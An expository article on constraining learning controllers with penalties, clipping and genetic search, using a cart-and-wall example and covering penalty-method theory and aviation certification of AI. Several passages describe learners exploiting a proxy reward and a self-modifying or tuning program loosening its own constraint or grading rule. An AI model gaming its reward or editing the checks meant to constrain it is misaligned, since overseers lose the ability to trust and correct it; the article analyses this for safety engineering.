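# Constraining learning controllers with penalties, clipping and genetic search, and the limits of what can be guaranteed

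## Background: controllers, search and constraints

A controller is the part of a machine or program that observes a situation and chooses what to do next. Examples include a thermostat and the software that steers a car. Engineers can write a controller by hand or have a computer search for one. To set up a search, they define an objective, a number that measures how well a controller does, and an algorithm tries one controller after another until the number stops improving. The algorithm uses only that number to compare controllers, so engineers must add anything else they care about, such as avoiding damage to the machine, as a restriction on the search.

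Three kinds of restriction are common. Penalty functions worsen the objective value when a constraint is violated, clipping moves a value back into a permitted range, and genetic search selects among a population of candidates. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about these methods for fixed problems with known equations. It is much less clear how many of those results still hold when the controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error, or a program that can rewrite parts of itself.

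### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart with a mass of 1 kg stands on a straight track, 4 m from a wall. Its motor can push or brake with a force of 2 newtons, and friction is negligible. The cart must reach a mark 1 m short of the wall as quickly as possible, and it must not hit the wall. Its controller pushes at full force until the wall is x metres away, then brakes at full force until the cart stops. The engineers choose only x.

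The objective, f(x), is the time the cart takes to reach the mark. The constraint is a condition that must hold whatever that time is. The cart speeds up over the first 4 − x metres. Because it brakes as hard as it accelerates, it needs another 4 − x metres to stop, and it has x metres left. So it stops in time if 4 − x ≤ x, which can be written as g(x) = 4 − 2x ≤ 0.

| Braking point x | Time to the mark | What happens |
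|---|---|---|
| 3 m | never arrives | stops 2 m from the wall |
| 2.5 m | 2.45 s | stops on the mark |
| 2.25 m | 1.94 s | stops 0.5 m from the wall |
| 2 m | 1.83 s | stops at the wall with nothing to spare |
| 1 m | 1.73 s | hits the wall at 2.8 m/s |

The general task is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0. Coello Coello gives the full version in *Constraint-Handling Techniques used with Evolutionary Algorithms*, where x is a list of numbers, there are several conditions g₁, g₂ and so on, and some conditions may be equalities. An x that meets every condition is feasible, and the feasible set contains all such x. For the cart, that set is every x from 2 to 4.

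The best feasible choice is x = 2, on the edge of the feasible set, and a controller that ignores the wall is only a tenth of a second faster. Optimal solutions often lie on the edge when the objective and the constraint conflict, which leaves no margin for error in the engineers' assumptions about the machine. If the brakes are a tenth weaker than assumed, the cart with x = 2 needs 2.22 m to stop and hits the wall.

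On a vehicle that moves freely the condition has to hold at every moment. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. They required its distance from each obstacle to be at least its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. (The cart above borrows its mass and its forces from their vehicle.)

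A hard constraint allows no exceptions, while a soft one can be violated for a penalty. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of the field, also list an intermediate kind, which must hold with a stated probability. They observe that one system often mixes the kinds, with limits on what the motors can do typically hard and limits on where the robot may be sometimes soft. A wall that is solid in reality can also be treated as a soft constraint in training. Fairbank, Prokhorov and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocontrol for fixed-length trajectories in environments with soft barriers*, let simulated agents pass through walls during training, for a heavy penalty, because learning tended to get stuck when every collision ended the run.

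### How a search finds a controller

The controller in the vehicle experiment is a neural network with two layers of 512 units, so it has more than a quarter of a million adjustable numbers, or weights. Choosing one number would not require a search algorithm, but algebra is little help in choosing this many.

If the engineers know their simulator's equations, they can calculate how a small change in each weight affects the score, then move all the weights a little in the direction that improves it. This method is called gradient search. Fairbank and colleagues write one step as Δw = α ∂R/∂w, where w stands for the weights, R for the total reward over a run and α for a small step size.

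Reinforcement learning does without the equations. It is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number that the learner receives after each action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most of its algorithms share: observe the state, apply an action, then observe the next state and the reward. The cart might receive −1 for every second that passes before it reaches the mark. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, state the aim in symbols, as finding the policy π (the usual name for a learned controller) that maximises

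J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

the expected sum of the rewards r, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Maximising a reward and minimising a cost are the same problem with the sign reversed.

Genetic search keeps a population of candidates. For the cart, it might start with fifty random values of x, score them, drop the worst, produce new values by mixing and randomly altering the survivors, and repeat. *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller Using SAFE/LEARNING Controllers* describes a genetic search for a neural controller to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless something keeps moving its base. Many candidates were bad, so a second, safe controller took over whenever the pole was in danger of falling.

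These searches can end in different places. A global optimum is the best choice anywhere, and a local optimum is one that no nearby choice beats. Suppose the engineers stop each run of the cart after 10 seconds and score a cart that has not arrived as 10. Every x above 2.5 then scores 10. A gradient search that starts at x = 3 finds no slope and stays there, while fifty random values between 0 and 4 will almost certainly include some below 2.5. *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) gives a similar reason for using evolutionary methods on air and water flows, which is that gradient search finds minima near the starting conditions, while evolutionary search has a chance of finding the global one. Evolutionary search can still miss it. Fairbank and colleagues, who work with gradients, concede that their own method often gets stuck in practice. In one of their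 examples, the path keeps switching between two ways past a corner.

### Four places to apply a restriction

Every search method scores a candidate, changes it, lets it act, and keeps or discards it. Engineers can intervene at each step.

A penalty changes the objective by adding to the cart's time for every metre it would overrun, so x = 1 no longer looks like the fastest choice.

Designers can leave the controller unchanged and restrict its output. If the controller outputs a command for 3 newtons and the motor is allowed at most 2, clipping reduces the command to 2. Projection extends this to permitted sets more complicated than a range by substituting the nearest permitted action. A component outside the learner that makes such substitutions for safety is called a safety filter, or shield.

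Constraints can restrict the learning step by limiting how far one update may change the controller. This limits how fast the controller changes but does little to limit what it eventually becomes. For example, if a cart controller's x can change by at most 0.1 m per update, it can still fall from 2.5 m to 1 m in fifteen updates, and the cart then hits the wall.

Or they can act on the pool of candidates, by discarding those that break the constraint or ranking them behind those that keep it.

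Stolz and colleagues intervened at all four points in a single controller. Their reward includes −10 for a collision and +10 for reaching the goal. A shield replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. They trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that clips its updates. They tried 100 configurations and kept the best five, whose clipping ranges lay between 0.10 and 0.15. They searched the configurations with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, but genetic search could serve the same purpose. The collision penalty, the clipped updates and the choice of configuration all influence which commands the network tends to give, but only the shield can stop a particular unsafe command from reaching the wheels.

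### Where the methods come from

Penalties are the oldest of these ideas and began in mechanics. In a May 1941 address, published in 1943 as *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, Courant considered a membrane, such as a drum skin, whose edge is free to move. He added an energy term that grows with the square of the edge's displacement v, multiplied by a coefficient γ. At equilibrium, the slope of the membrane at the edge then equals γv. As γ grows without limit, v must shrink to zero, and the free membrane becomes a clamped one. Courant concluded that rigid constraints "are only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces".

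Two decades later the idea became a general method of optimisation. C. W. Carroll had proposed replacing a constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones, and *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing, a Primal-Dual Method* (Fiacco and McCormick, 1964) supplied the theory for convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one. The cart problem with its 10-second cut-off is not convex, and training a neural network generally is not either.

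Genetic algorithms have a different origin. John Holland invented them in the 1960s and gave them a mathematical framework in *Adaptation in natural and artificial systems* (Holland, 1975), whose subtitle lists control among the applications. According to *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work, Holland sought a general theory of adaptation and believed that adaptive systems never reach a final optimum. In Courant's membrane problem, by contrast, the limit is what matters. Coello Coello describes evolutionary algorithms as unconstrained search techniques and reports that their users most often handle constraints by borrowing penalties.

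### Solvers, learners and proxies

The cart problem as first posed needs no learning. The mass, forces and distances are known, and a few lines of algebra give x = 2 and prove that no feasible choice is faster under that rule. A classical solver does the same on a larger scale for a fixed, known problem. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives the standard example: if linear equations describe the machine and the cost is quadratic, theory gives the optimal controller directly, called the linear-quadratic regulator. When constraints apply while the machine runs, model predictive control repeatedly solves a constrained problem over a short stretch of the future. The theoretical guarantees for both methods hold for the model, and for the machine only as far as the model fits it.

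A heuristic learner is a learning system whose method usually works but comes with no proof of how good or how safe its result is. A typical example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. El Mabsout notes that agents trained on the same reward can behave quite differently, sometimes only because of the random seed. Such a learner might settle on x = 2.1 for the cart, or on 1.95, and its training record would not show which side of the line it was on unless somebody had measured that. Garnier and colleagues use "heuristic learning" more narrowly, for AI coding agents that write explicit control programs, test them and revise them. Their programs matched or beat the best reinforcement learning controllers in 10 of 13 fluid-flow tasks, and they have the advantage over a network that a person can read them. They still fit the broader definition, because the evidence for them is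 test scores.

Every learner works from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Garnier and colleagues point out that the reward in flow control is a simplified substitute for engineering aims such as lower drag. A learner exploits a proxy when it improves the measured score without a matching improvement in what the designers want. The cart does this at x = 1, where it records the best time in the table but then hits the wall.

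A self-modifying learner can change its own code, its learning rule or its criteria for accepting changes. Programs that alter their own instructions as they run have a long history (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), but language models that write good code have made the idea far more practical. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, grades each new version on a set of research tasks, and keeps a version only if it beats the best grade so far. In eight days it produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

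The agent's search policy and memory could change, but the acceptance rule and the agent that wrote the rewrites stayed the same throughout that run, so AIDE² is a fairly restrained example. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also modify the process that generates their modifications. The grade in AIDE² is an average of test scores, used as a proxy for skill at research. A system with access to its own acceptance rule could also raise its grade by changing how the grading works.

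## What counts as a guarantee

Engineers use the word "guarantee" for several promises of very different strength. In the cart problem, the constraint g ≤ 0 means that the cart stops before the wall. Four statements about it can each pass for a guarantee:

| The constraint holds | In symbols | What the cart may still do |
|---|---|---|
| always | g ≤ 0 in every run | stop at the wall with nothing to spare |
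| with a stated probability | Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 0.99 | hit the wall in one run in 100, at any speed |
| on average | E[cost of violations] ≤ d | hit it hard, if it does so rarely |
| in the limit | g tends to 0 or less as the search goes on | hit it in every run so far |

Brunke and colleagues rank their hard, probabilistic and soft constraints as safety Levels III, II and I. The probability at Level II applies to each time step separately. At Level I, designers either relax the constraint by an amount ε and add a penalty for ε to the objective, or limit the expected total cost of violations over a whole run to d, as is usual in constrained reinforcement learning. Neither method rules out a violation in any particular run. Still, tests can show that a controller exceeds the limit d, whereas a penalty alone sets no limit on how often violations happen.

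The level a method reaches depends largely on what its designers know beforehand. In the survey, methods that start from a model of the robot and learn only the uncertain part typically reach Level II or III, as do methods that restrict a learned controller's output or hand over to a backup controller known to be safe. Reinforcement learning methods that begin without a model or known constraints usually stay at Level I. Brunke and colleagues conclude that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

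### Averages, probabilities and limits

Suppose the engineers allow an average cost of 25 per episode, where an episode is one run from start to finish. Under one controller, the cart incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and smashes into the wall in the other, at a cost of 2,000. The average is 20, so this controller meets the limit. A controller that scrapes the wall in every episode, at a cost of 26 each time, fails even though it never causes more than a scratch.

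If costs are never negative, a limit on the average cost also limits how often rare disasters can occur. With an average of at most 25, a cost of 2,000 or more can occur in at most 25/2,000 of episodes, or 1.25%. The engineers can get a tighter guarantee by assigning a cost of 1 to any episode with a violation and 0 to the rest. The average cost is then the probability of a violation, so a limit of 0.01 guarantees at least a 99% chance that an episode has no violation.

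Averaging g itself can accidentally give a much weaker guarantee, because g is negative when the cart has room to spare. For this cart, g = 4 − 2x, so four runs at x = 2.25 score −0.5 each and one run at x = 1 scores 2. The average is zero, so the cart meets an average limit of zero even though it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s in one run out of five.

Small probabilities of failure also add up over time. If each update to a controller has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one bad update in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance down to 1%, engineers would need to limit the risk of each update to about 0.001%.

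The 63% figure depends on the bad updates being independent. The total risk would still be 0.1% if they always occurred together, and 100% if no two ever did. We can therefore infer very little about a long series of updates from a guarantee on each one unless we also know how the failures are related. This matters for a self-modifying learner, which takes a new risk with each change it accepts. It also matters for ordinary controllers, because the Level II probability applies to each time step, and a controller that issues ten commands a second completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

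A guarantee that holds in the limit may not hold at any point before it. A search that tries x = 1.9, then 1.99, then 1.999 and so on converges to the best feasible choice, x = 2, but the cart hits the wall on every try, at 0.89, 0.28 and 0.09 m/s the first three times. Similarly, the edge of Courant's membrane still moves a little at any coefficient an engineer could use. Such a theorem is useful to an engineer who also knows how far the search has got.

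The limit can also concern when the guarantee holds while the machine is running. El Mabsout compares two requirements for an oven, never reaching 400°F and eventually settling at 200°F. An oven can overshoot 400°F, ruin its own components and still meet the second requirement. Engineers can write intermediate requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One of El Mabsout's examples lets the oven exceed 400°F but requires it to drop back below 400°F within one second and stay there for at least ten seconds.

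### During learning and afterwards

A guarantee may cover the finished controller, the process of learning it, or both. According to Brunke and colleagues, a robot that works near people can be certified only if its finished controller is safe, while safety during learning prevents expensive hardware damage and can help the learning converge.

Suppose the cart's learner settles on x = 2.1 after 300 collisions. The finished controller is safe, but training it wrecked many carts. If the engineers instead line the wall with foam during training, learning does no harm, but that isn't evidence that the finished controller will be safe near a bare wall. Simulators raise the same problem. El Mabsout notes that engineers often train in simulation because exploration is unsafe, and that controllers trained this way may fail on the real machine because its dynamics differ from the simulator's.

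Enforcing safety requirements while a system gathers data also limits what can be learned from the data about unsafe conditions. A cart that is never allowed to try an x below 2 will never record a collision, so its data cannot show how close to the wall it has been working. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) describes this limit for AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the document unchanged from an ISO/IEC technical report.

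Some systems keep learning after they enter service. They have no finished controller and run every experiment while in use, so the only kind of safety available to them is safety during learning.

### Five conditions

Whatever its strength, a guarantee rests on assumptions. Five of them matter particularly for controllers, and the cart can break each one separately.

The constraint has to match what the designers intend, a condition we can call specification. The cart's constraint covers only the wall, so if somebody is standing half a metre in front of it, a cart with x = 2 satisfies the constraint but runs into them. With machine learning, the designers may never have written the requirement down. According to the ISO/IEC text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification, which leaves testers without individual statements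 to check. The text also describes a camera system rewarded for detecting people. The system learns to follow the same people around because this earns the highest score, and it may then miss a critical event elsewhere.

Measurement is the condition that violations are detected. Suppose a switch on the cart's bumper detects collisions, but only impacts above 1 m/s. At x = 1.9 the cart hits the wall at 0.89 m/s, so the log shows no collision. Any method that works from the log will treat 1.9 as feasible.

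Many theorems describe the best solution to a problem, so they apply only if the search finds it, a requirement called the solution condition. Suppose the penalty for overrunning is heavy enough that the best score lies exactly at x = 2. A search starts at x = 1 and moves steadily towards 2, but runs out of computing budget at 1.8. The theorem about the best score is still true, but the cart uses 1.8 and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. Some guarantees avoid this condition, such as a limit on motor force enforced by separate hardware, which holds wherever the search ends.

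A guarantee also requires stationarity, meaning that the world stays as the engineers modelled it. With new brakes, a cart set to x = 2.05 needs 1.95 m to stop and has 10 cm to spare. After the brakes lose a tenth of their force, it needs 2.17 m and hits the wall, even though its controller has not changed. The ISO/IEC text gives industrial examples of such drift, including a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. In another example, a model judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine, and someone later increases the machine's speed.

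Engineers can partly protect a guarantee against drift by proving it for a range of conditions. If the cart must stop safely with any braking force from 1.8 newtons upwards, x has to be at least 2.11. With new brakes, the cart then reaches its mark in 1.87 seconds instead of 1.83. Robust control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, works the same way. Designers set bounds on the disturbances in advance and plan for the worst case within them. Wide bounds usually lead to poor performance, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance falls outside the bounds.

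The last condition, separation, is that the learner cannot alter the mechanism that enforces the constraint. Suppose the rule "x must be at least 2" sits in a settings file, and the program that tunes the cart can write to that file. Its search may then cut the time from 1.83 to 1.73 seconds by loosening the constraint, lowering the limit to 1. One remedy in the ISO/IEC text for a system that exploits its reward is to have an independent system check the rewards it claims. This only helps if the learner cannot change the checker.

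### What certifiers accept

Certifiers rely more on evidence than on theorems. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines safety assurance as all the work and documents that justify calling a risk acceptable. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that neural networks fit badly into the usual process because designers normally trace each part of a system back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for thousands of learned weights.

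The roadmap mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI can go through safety assurance at design time. The manufacturer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the system can be updated. Learned components are already in use to some extent. The FAA cites the latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance, in which risk models developed through machine learning replaced an older scenario-based design.

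No one can qualify each version of a learning AI, because it changes in flight. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or be built into the operating environment. It treats the problem as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a narrower scope in the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The guidance covers models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so it does not cover a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator, even if nobody plans to change it again.

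Both agencies also consider how much damage a failure could do. Aviation assigns each function an assurance level based on the effect its failure could have: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). According to its concept paper, EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. It will start with level D for unsupervised learning, which works without labels.

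A draft industry standard has much the same limits. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, presented it to the FAA in August 2025. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first edition that covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to level C. It excludes online learning to limit risk. The slides justify freezing models on the grounds that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a separate study of reinforcement learning to follow by June 2027.

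In Europe, EASA (2026) put a new issue of its concept paper out for comment until 12 August, adding reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or be absent. The announcement does not mention online learning. The agency is developing formal rules separately, and in November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. By September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

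Outside aviation, the ISO/IEC report raises the same objection to systems that keep changing. Continuous improvement gradually moves a model's behaviour away from what the testers examined, which undermines the testing that showed it to be safe. Freezing the model prevents this, but its surroundings can still change, so the FAA expects developers to consider the full range of operating conditions in advance and relies on monitoring in service to catch departures from that range.

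The ISO/IEC report is guidance, and a set of requirements is still in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects for the first part: AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The third would give designers a recognised way to put a component they can verify around one they cannot. A comment period on the committee draft of a companion volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, ended in April 2026.

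## Penalty functions and the theorems behind them

A penalty function turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so engineers can use any method that minimises a number. Most penalties are quadratic penalties, exact penalties, barriers or augmented Lagrangians.

We can try all four on the small problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. Without the constraint, the answer would be x = 3. The best feasible choice is x = 1, where the objective is 4. In the notation used for the cart, the constraint is g(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0.

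### The quadratic penalty

Courant's membrane had a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the violation. For constraints g₁, g₂ and so on, the search minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + μ [ max(0, g₁(x))² + max(0, g₂(x))² + … ].

The term max(0, g) is zero where the constraint holds and equals the size of the violation elsewhere. The penalty coefficient is μ. Many textbooks use μ/2, so their coefficients are twice as large for the same penalty. An equality constraint h(x) = 0 adds μh(x)².

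In the example, Q is (x − 3)² + μ(x − 1)² beyond the boundary, and it is lowest at x = 1 + 2/(1 + μ). With μ = 1, 9 and 99, the minimum is at x = 2, 1.2 and 1.02. No finite μ gives exactly 1, because at the boundary the objective is still falling at a rate of 4 while the penalty's slope is zero, so a small enough violation always lowers Q.

The usual procedure is to solve a series of penalised problems with growing coefficients, starting each search from the previous answer. Nocedal and Wright (2006) report in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of *Numerical Optimization*, that practitioners sometimes solve just one problem with a large μ, and that the result may be inaccurate unless they know the application well. Engineers who need x ≤ 1 to hold exactly could also start the penalty below 1. If it starts at 0.97 and μ is 99, the answer is 0.99. But to choose that margin,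 they need to know roughly how steep the objective is at the boundary.

Large coefficients also slow the search down. Suppose we add a second variable y, so that the objective is (x − 3)² + y². A gradient search diverges in x if its step size is above 1/(1 + μ). With μ = 9, a step size just under 0.1 reduces the error in y a hundredfold in about 20 steps. With μ = 9,999, the step size has to be a thousand times smaller, and the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps. This problem, called ill-conditioning, is the main practical reason for using something other than the quadratic penalty.

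### The exact penalty

The exact penalty leaves out the square:

φ(x) = f(x) + μ [ max(0, g₁(x)) + max(0, g₂(x)) + … ].

An equality constraint h(x) = 0 adds μ times the absolute value of h(x) to the objective. In the example, μ = 2 gives x = 2 and μ = 3 gives x = 1.5, but every μ of 4 or more gives exactly x = 1.

The threshold of 4 is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint is relaxed. If the limit moves from 1 to 1.01, the best value falls by about 0.04, from 4 to 3.96, which is four times the change in the limit. A penalty of at least 4 per unit of violation therefore cancels any gain from crossing the boundary.

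For the cart, the multiplier is about 0.15 seconds per metre of overrun. If the engineers add 0.2 seconds per metre to the cart's time, the best score is at exactly x = 2. If they add only 0.1, it is at about x = 1.86, and the cart hits the wall at about 1 m/s. The multiplier is rarely known before the problem is solved. Nocedal and Wright recount that exact penalties fell out of favour in the 1990s because μ was hard to choose. Interest later revived, partly because penalties can handle degenerate problems, whose constraints break the usual regularity conditions. Newer rules for updating μ also appear to have largely overcome the difficulty of choosing it, at least in some implementations.

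The exact penalty has a kink at the boundary, where its slope jumps. In the example with μ = 10, a gradient search with a step size of 0.1 keeps crossing back and forth over x = 1. Nocedal and Wright show that a penalty of this simple form must have a kink to be exact. A smooth one would be flat at the boundary and could not balance an objective that is still falling there.

### The barrier

A barrier acts inside the feasible set and grows without limit as the search approaches the edge. The logarithmic barrier method minimises

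f(x) − ε [ ln(−g₁(x)) + ln(−g₂(x)) + … ]

for a series of positive ε that shrinks towards zero. An alternative, the inverse barrier, replaces each −ln(−g) by −1/g. In the example the logarithmic barrier gives x = 2 − √(1 + ε/2), so ε = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give 0.775, 0.975 and 0.9975.

All of these answers are feasible, so if computing time runs out early, a barrier method leaves the engineers with a cautious controller, whereas the quadratic penalty leaves them with one that breaks the constraint. But a barrier method has to start from a point that satisfies every inequality with some margin. Equality constraints allow no margin, so engineers have to handle them another way.

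The software also has to check every step and reject infeasible points. Just past x = 1, the inverse barrier 1/(1 − x) is a huge negative number, so a search that jumped over the boundary would otherwise find an excellent score on the infeasible side.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method reduces the violation without needing an ever larger coefficient. Birgin and Martínez (2007), in *Practical Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, explain it as a shifted penalty. Suppose the quadratic penalty with μ = 9 has given x = 1.2, a violation of 0.2. The engineers leave μ alone, start the penalty 0.2 earlier, at x = 0.8, and search again. If some violation remains, they shift the start by that amount as well. The function is

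L(x) = f(x) + μ [ max(0, g₁(x) + s₁)² + max(0, g₂(x) + s₂)² + … ],

and after each search every shift s becomes max(0, s + g(x)). The standard notation is ρ = 2μ and λ = ρs, which turns each term into (ρ/2)·max(0, g + λ/ρ)². The number λ is a running estimate of the Lagrange multiplier.

In the example, four searches with μ fixed at 9 give the same answers as four searches with the quadratic penalty and a coefficient that grows about tenfold each time:

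| Search | Answer x | Quadratic penalty: coefficient needed | Augmented Lagrangian: shift s, with μ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 99 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.002 | 999 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.0002 | 9,999 | 0.222 |

The multiplier estimate rises from 0 to 3.6, then 3.96, then 3.996. The answers still approach 1 from the infeasible side, so the constraint holds exactly only in the limit.

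*The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a survey by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), traces the formal augmented Lagrangian method to work by Hestenes and Powell in the 1960s. *On Penalty and Multiplier Methods for Constrained Minimization* (Bertsekas, 1976) explained why the method is fast. Under standard smoothness conditions, the error in x is at most a constant times the error in the multiplier estimate, divided by the penalty coefficient. The quadratic penalty method in effect leaves the estimate at zero, so it can reduce the error only by raising the coefficient.

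### What the theorems assume

The main theorem about the quadratic penalty has a short proof. Let x* be the best feasible point, and let x̂ be the global minimum of Q for some coefficient μ. Since x* incurs no penalty, Q(x*) is just f(x*), and Q(x̂) cannot be higher. So

f(x̂) + μ v(x̂) ≤ f(x*), and therefore v(x̂) ≤ [ f(x*) − f(x̂) ] / μ,

where v is the sum of the squared violations. Now let μ grow without limit. If the answers x̂ converge to some point, the violation there must be zero. Its objective value is also no worse than f(x*), so it solves the original problem. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* also covers multiplier terms, as long as the multipliers stay bounded. It requires the functions to be continuous, but they don't have to be convex.

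The inequality also bounds the violation at a finite coefficient. In the example f is never negative, so (x̂ − 1)² ≤ 4/μ. With μ = 99 this guarantees that the answer is within about 0.2 of the boundary, and it is actually 0.02 away. The inequality also implies that f(x̂) is never above f(x*), so the penalised answer scores at least as well on the original objective as the best feasible one (here 3.92 against 4). Engineers who compare controllers on the objective alone may well pick one that breaks the constraint.

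All of this assumes that the search finds the global minimum of every penalised problem. Nocedal and Wright write that convergence to the global solution therefore "cannot be attained in general".

Birgin and Martínez cite a theorem for the augmented Lagrangian that allows each search to be approximate. If each search comes within ε of the global minimum of its penalised problem, any point the solutions converge to is feasible and has an objective value within ε of the best feasible value. For some problems, deterministic global optimisation can find such solutions. One method, αBB, has done so where the functions had continuous second derivatives and the constraints left outside the penalty were linear.

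The barrier theorem has the same form. The barrier lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that each barrier problem is solved to its global minimum and that every feasible point can be approached from the strict interior. Any point the solutions converge to is then a global minimum of the original problem. According to slides from Argonne National Laboratory, if the search misses the barrier problem's global minimum, the method may not converge even to a local minimum of the original.

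Most practical searches stop wherever the slope is close to zero, and much less can be proved about them. Nocedal and Wright prove that if each search with the quadratic penalty stops at such a point, with a tolerance that shrinks as μ grows, then any point the answers converge to is either feasible or a point where the squared violation is flat. If it is feasible and the constraints' gradients are linearly independent there, it satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. These are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and they mean roughly that no small feasible move improves the objective at first order. If it is infeasible, the search can be stuck. For instance, a simulated robot might end up in a corridor too narrow for it, overlapping both walls equally. Moving toward either wall increases one overlap by as much as it reduces the other, which increases the sum of their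 squares, so a larger coefficient only holds the robot there more firmly.

Newer theory has not removed this gap. According to Deng and colleagues, recent work on nonconvex problems proves convergence to stationary points, where the first-order conditions hold, and sometimes to points that also pass a second-order test. Neither kind of point has to be a global minimum. *Complexity of quadratic penalty methods with adaptive accuracy under a PL condition* (2026) notes that the traditional analysis also gives a guarantee only in the limit.

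Other theorems are only local. The exactness theorem in Nocedal and Wright guarantees that once μ exceeds the largest multiplier, a strict local solution of the original problem that meets the first-order conditions is also a local minimum of the penalised one. It does not rule out a lower value elsewhere. The analysis by Bertsekas applies only if the searches stay near one particular minimum. If they move to another, he writes, there is no reason to expect the multiplier method to do better or worse than the plain penalty.

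The global theorems require an exhaustive search, and the local ones require a search that stays close to the correct solution. Many heuristic methods search widely but not exhaustively, so they meet neither requirement.

### When a better search defeats the penalty

At a fixed coefficient, a more powerful search can make a penalty less reliable, even though the global theorems require the best possible minimisation. One example is minimising −x³ subject to x ≤ 1, with the quadratic penalty 60·max(0, x − 1)². The best feasible choice is x = 1, where the objective is −1.

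| x | Penalised objective |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | −1.04 |
| 10 | 3,860 |
| 39 | 27,321 |
| 58 | −172 |
| 100 | −411,940 |

The penalised objective has a local minimum near x = 1.03, then rises to a peak at about x = 39. Beyond the peak it falls without bound, because x³ eventually outgrows any multiple of x². From about x = 58 it is lower than at the local minimum.

A gradient search that takes small steps ends near 1.03 whether it starts at 0.5 or at 30, so engineers who tested the penalty with that search would conclude that it works. Suppose they keep the same penalty but switch to a search that draws fifty random values between 0 and 100 and keeps the one with the best score. At least one value will almost certainly be above 58, beyond the ridge that the gradient search did not cross, and the new search will return the largest value it drew.

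Raising the coefficient moves the crossover further away but does not remove it. The crossover is at roughly x = μ − 2, so a coefficient of 6,000 puts it near 5,998. The global theorem does not apply at any coefficient, because the penalised problem has no global minimum. An exact penalty with the same coefficient of 60 has a local minimum at exactly x = 1, as the exactness theorem guarantees, but the penalised objective falls below its value there beyond about x = 7.2.

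Functions other than cubes have this flaw too. Nocedal and Wright warn that all the penalty functions in their chapter can be unbounded below even if the original problem has a unique solution. Researchers call this effect greediness. *Outer Trust-Region Method for Constrained Optimization* (Birgin, Castelani and colleagues, 2011) studied it in Algencan, a solver based on the augmented Lagrangian. One test problem was to minimise the sum of −xᵢ⁸ + xᵢ over ten variables, inside a sphere of radius 1. Algencan started inside the sphere, but its first search jumped to a point where every variable was about 400 and the objective was about −6.5 × 10²¹. Raising the penalty coefficient to 10⁸ and beyond did not bring the search back, and Algencan stopped at an infeasible point.

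They also compared a weaker and a stronger search on a problem with the constraint x² = 1, so only −1 and 1 were feasible. The ordinary version of Algencan, which searches locally, started at 2 and in four rounds reached x = 1, the worse of the two feasible points. A second version tried to solve each penalised problem globally, using 100 random starting points as well as the previous answer. It found a deep infeasible valley among the negative numbers and never left it.

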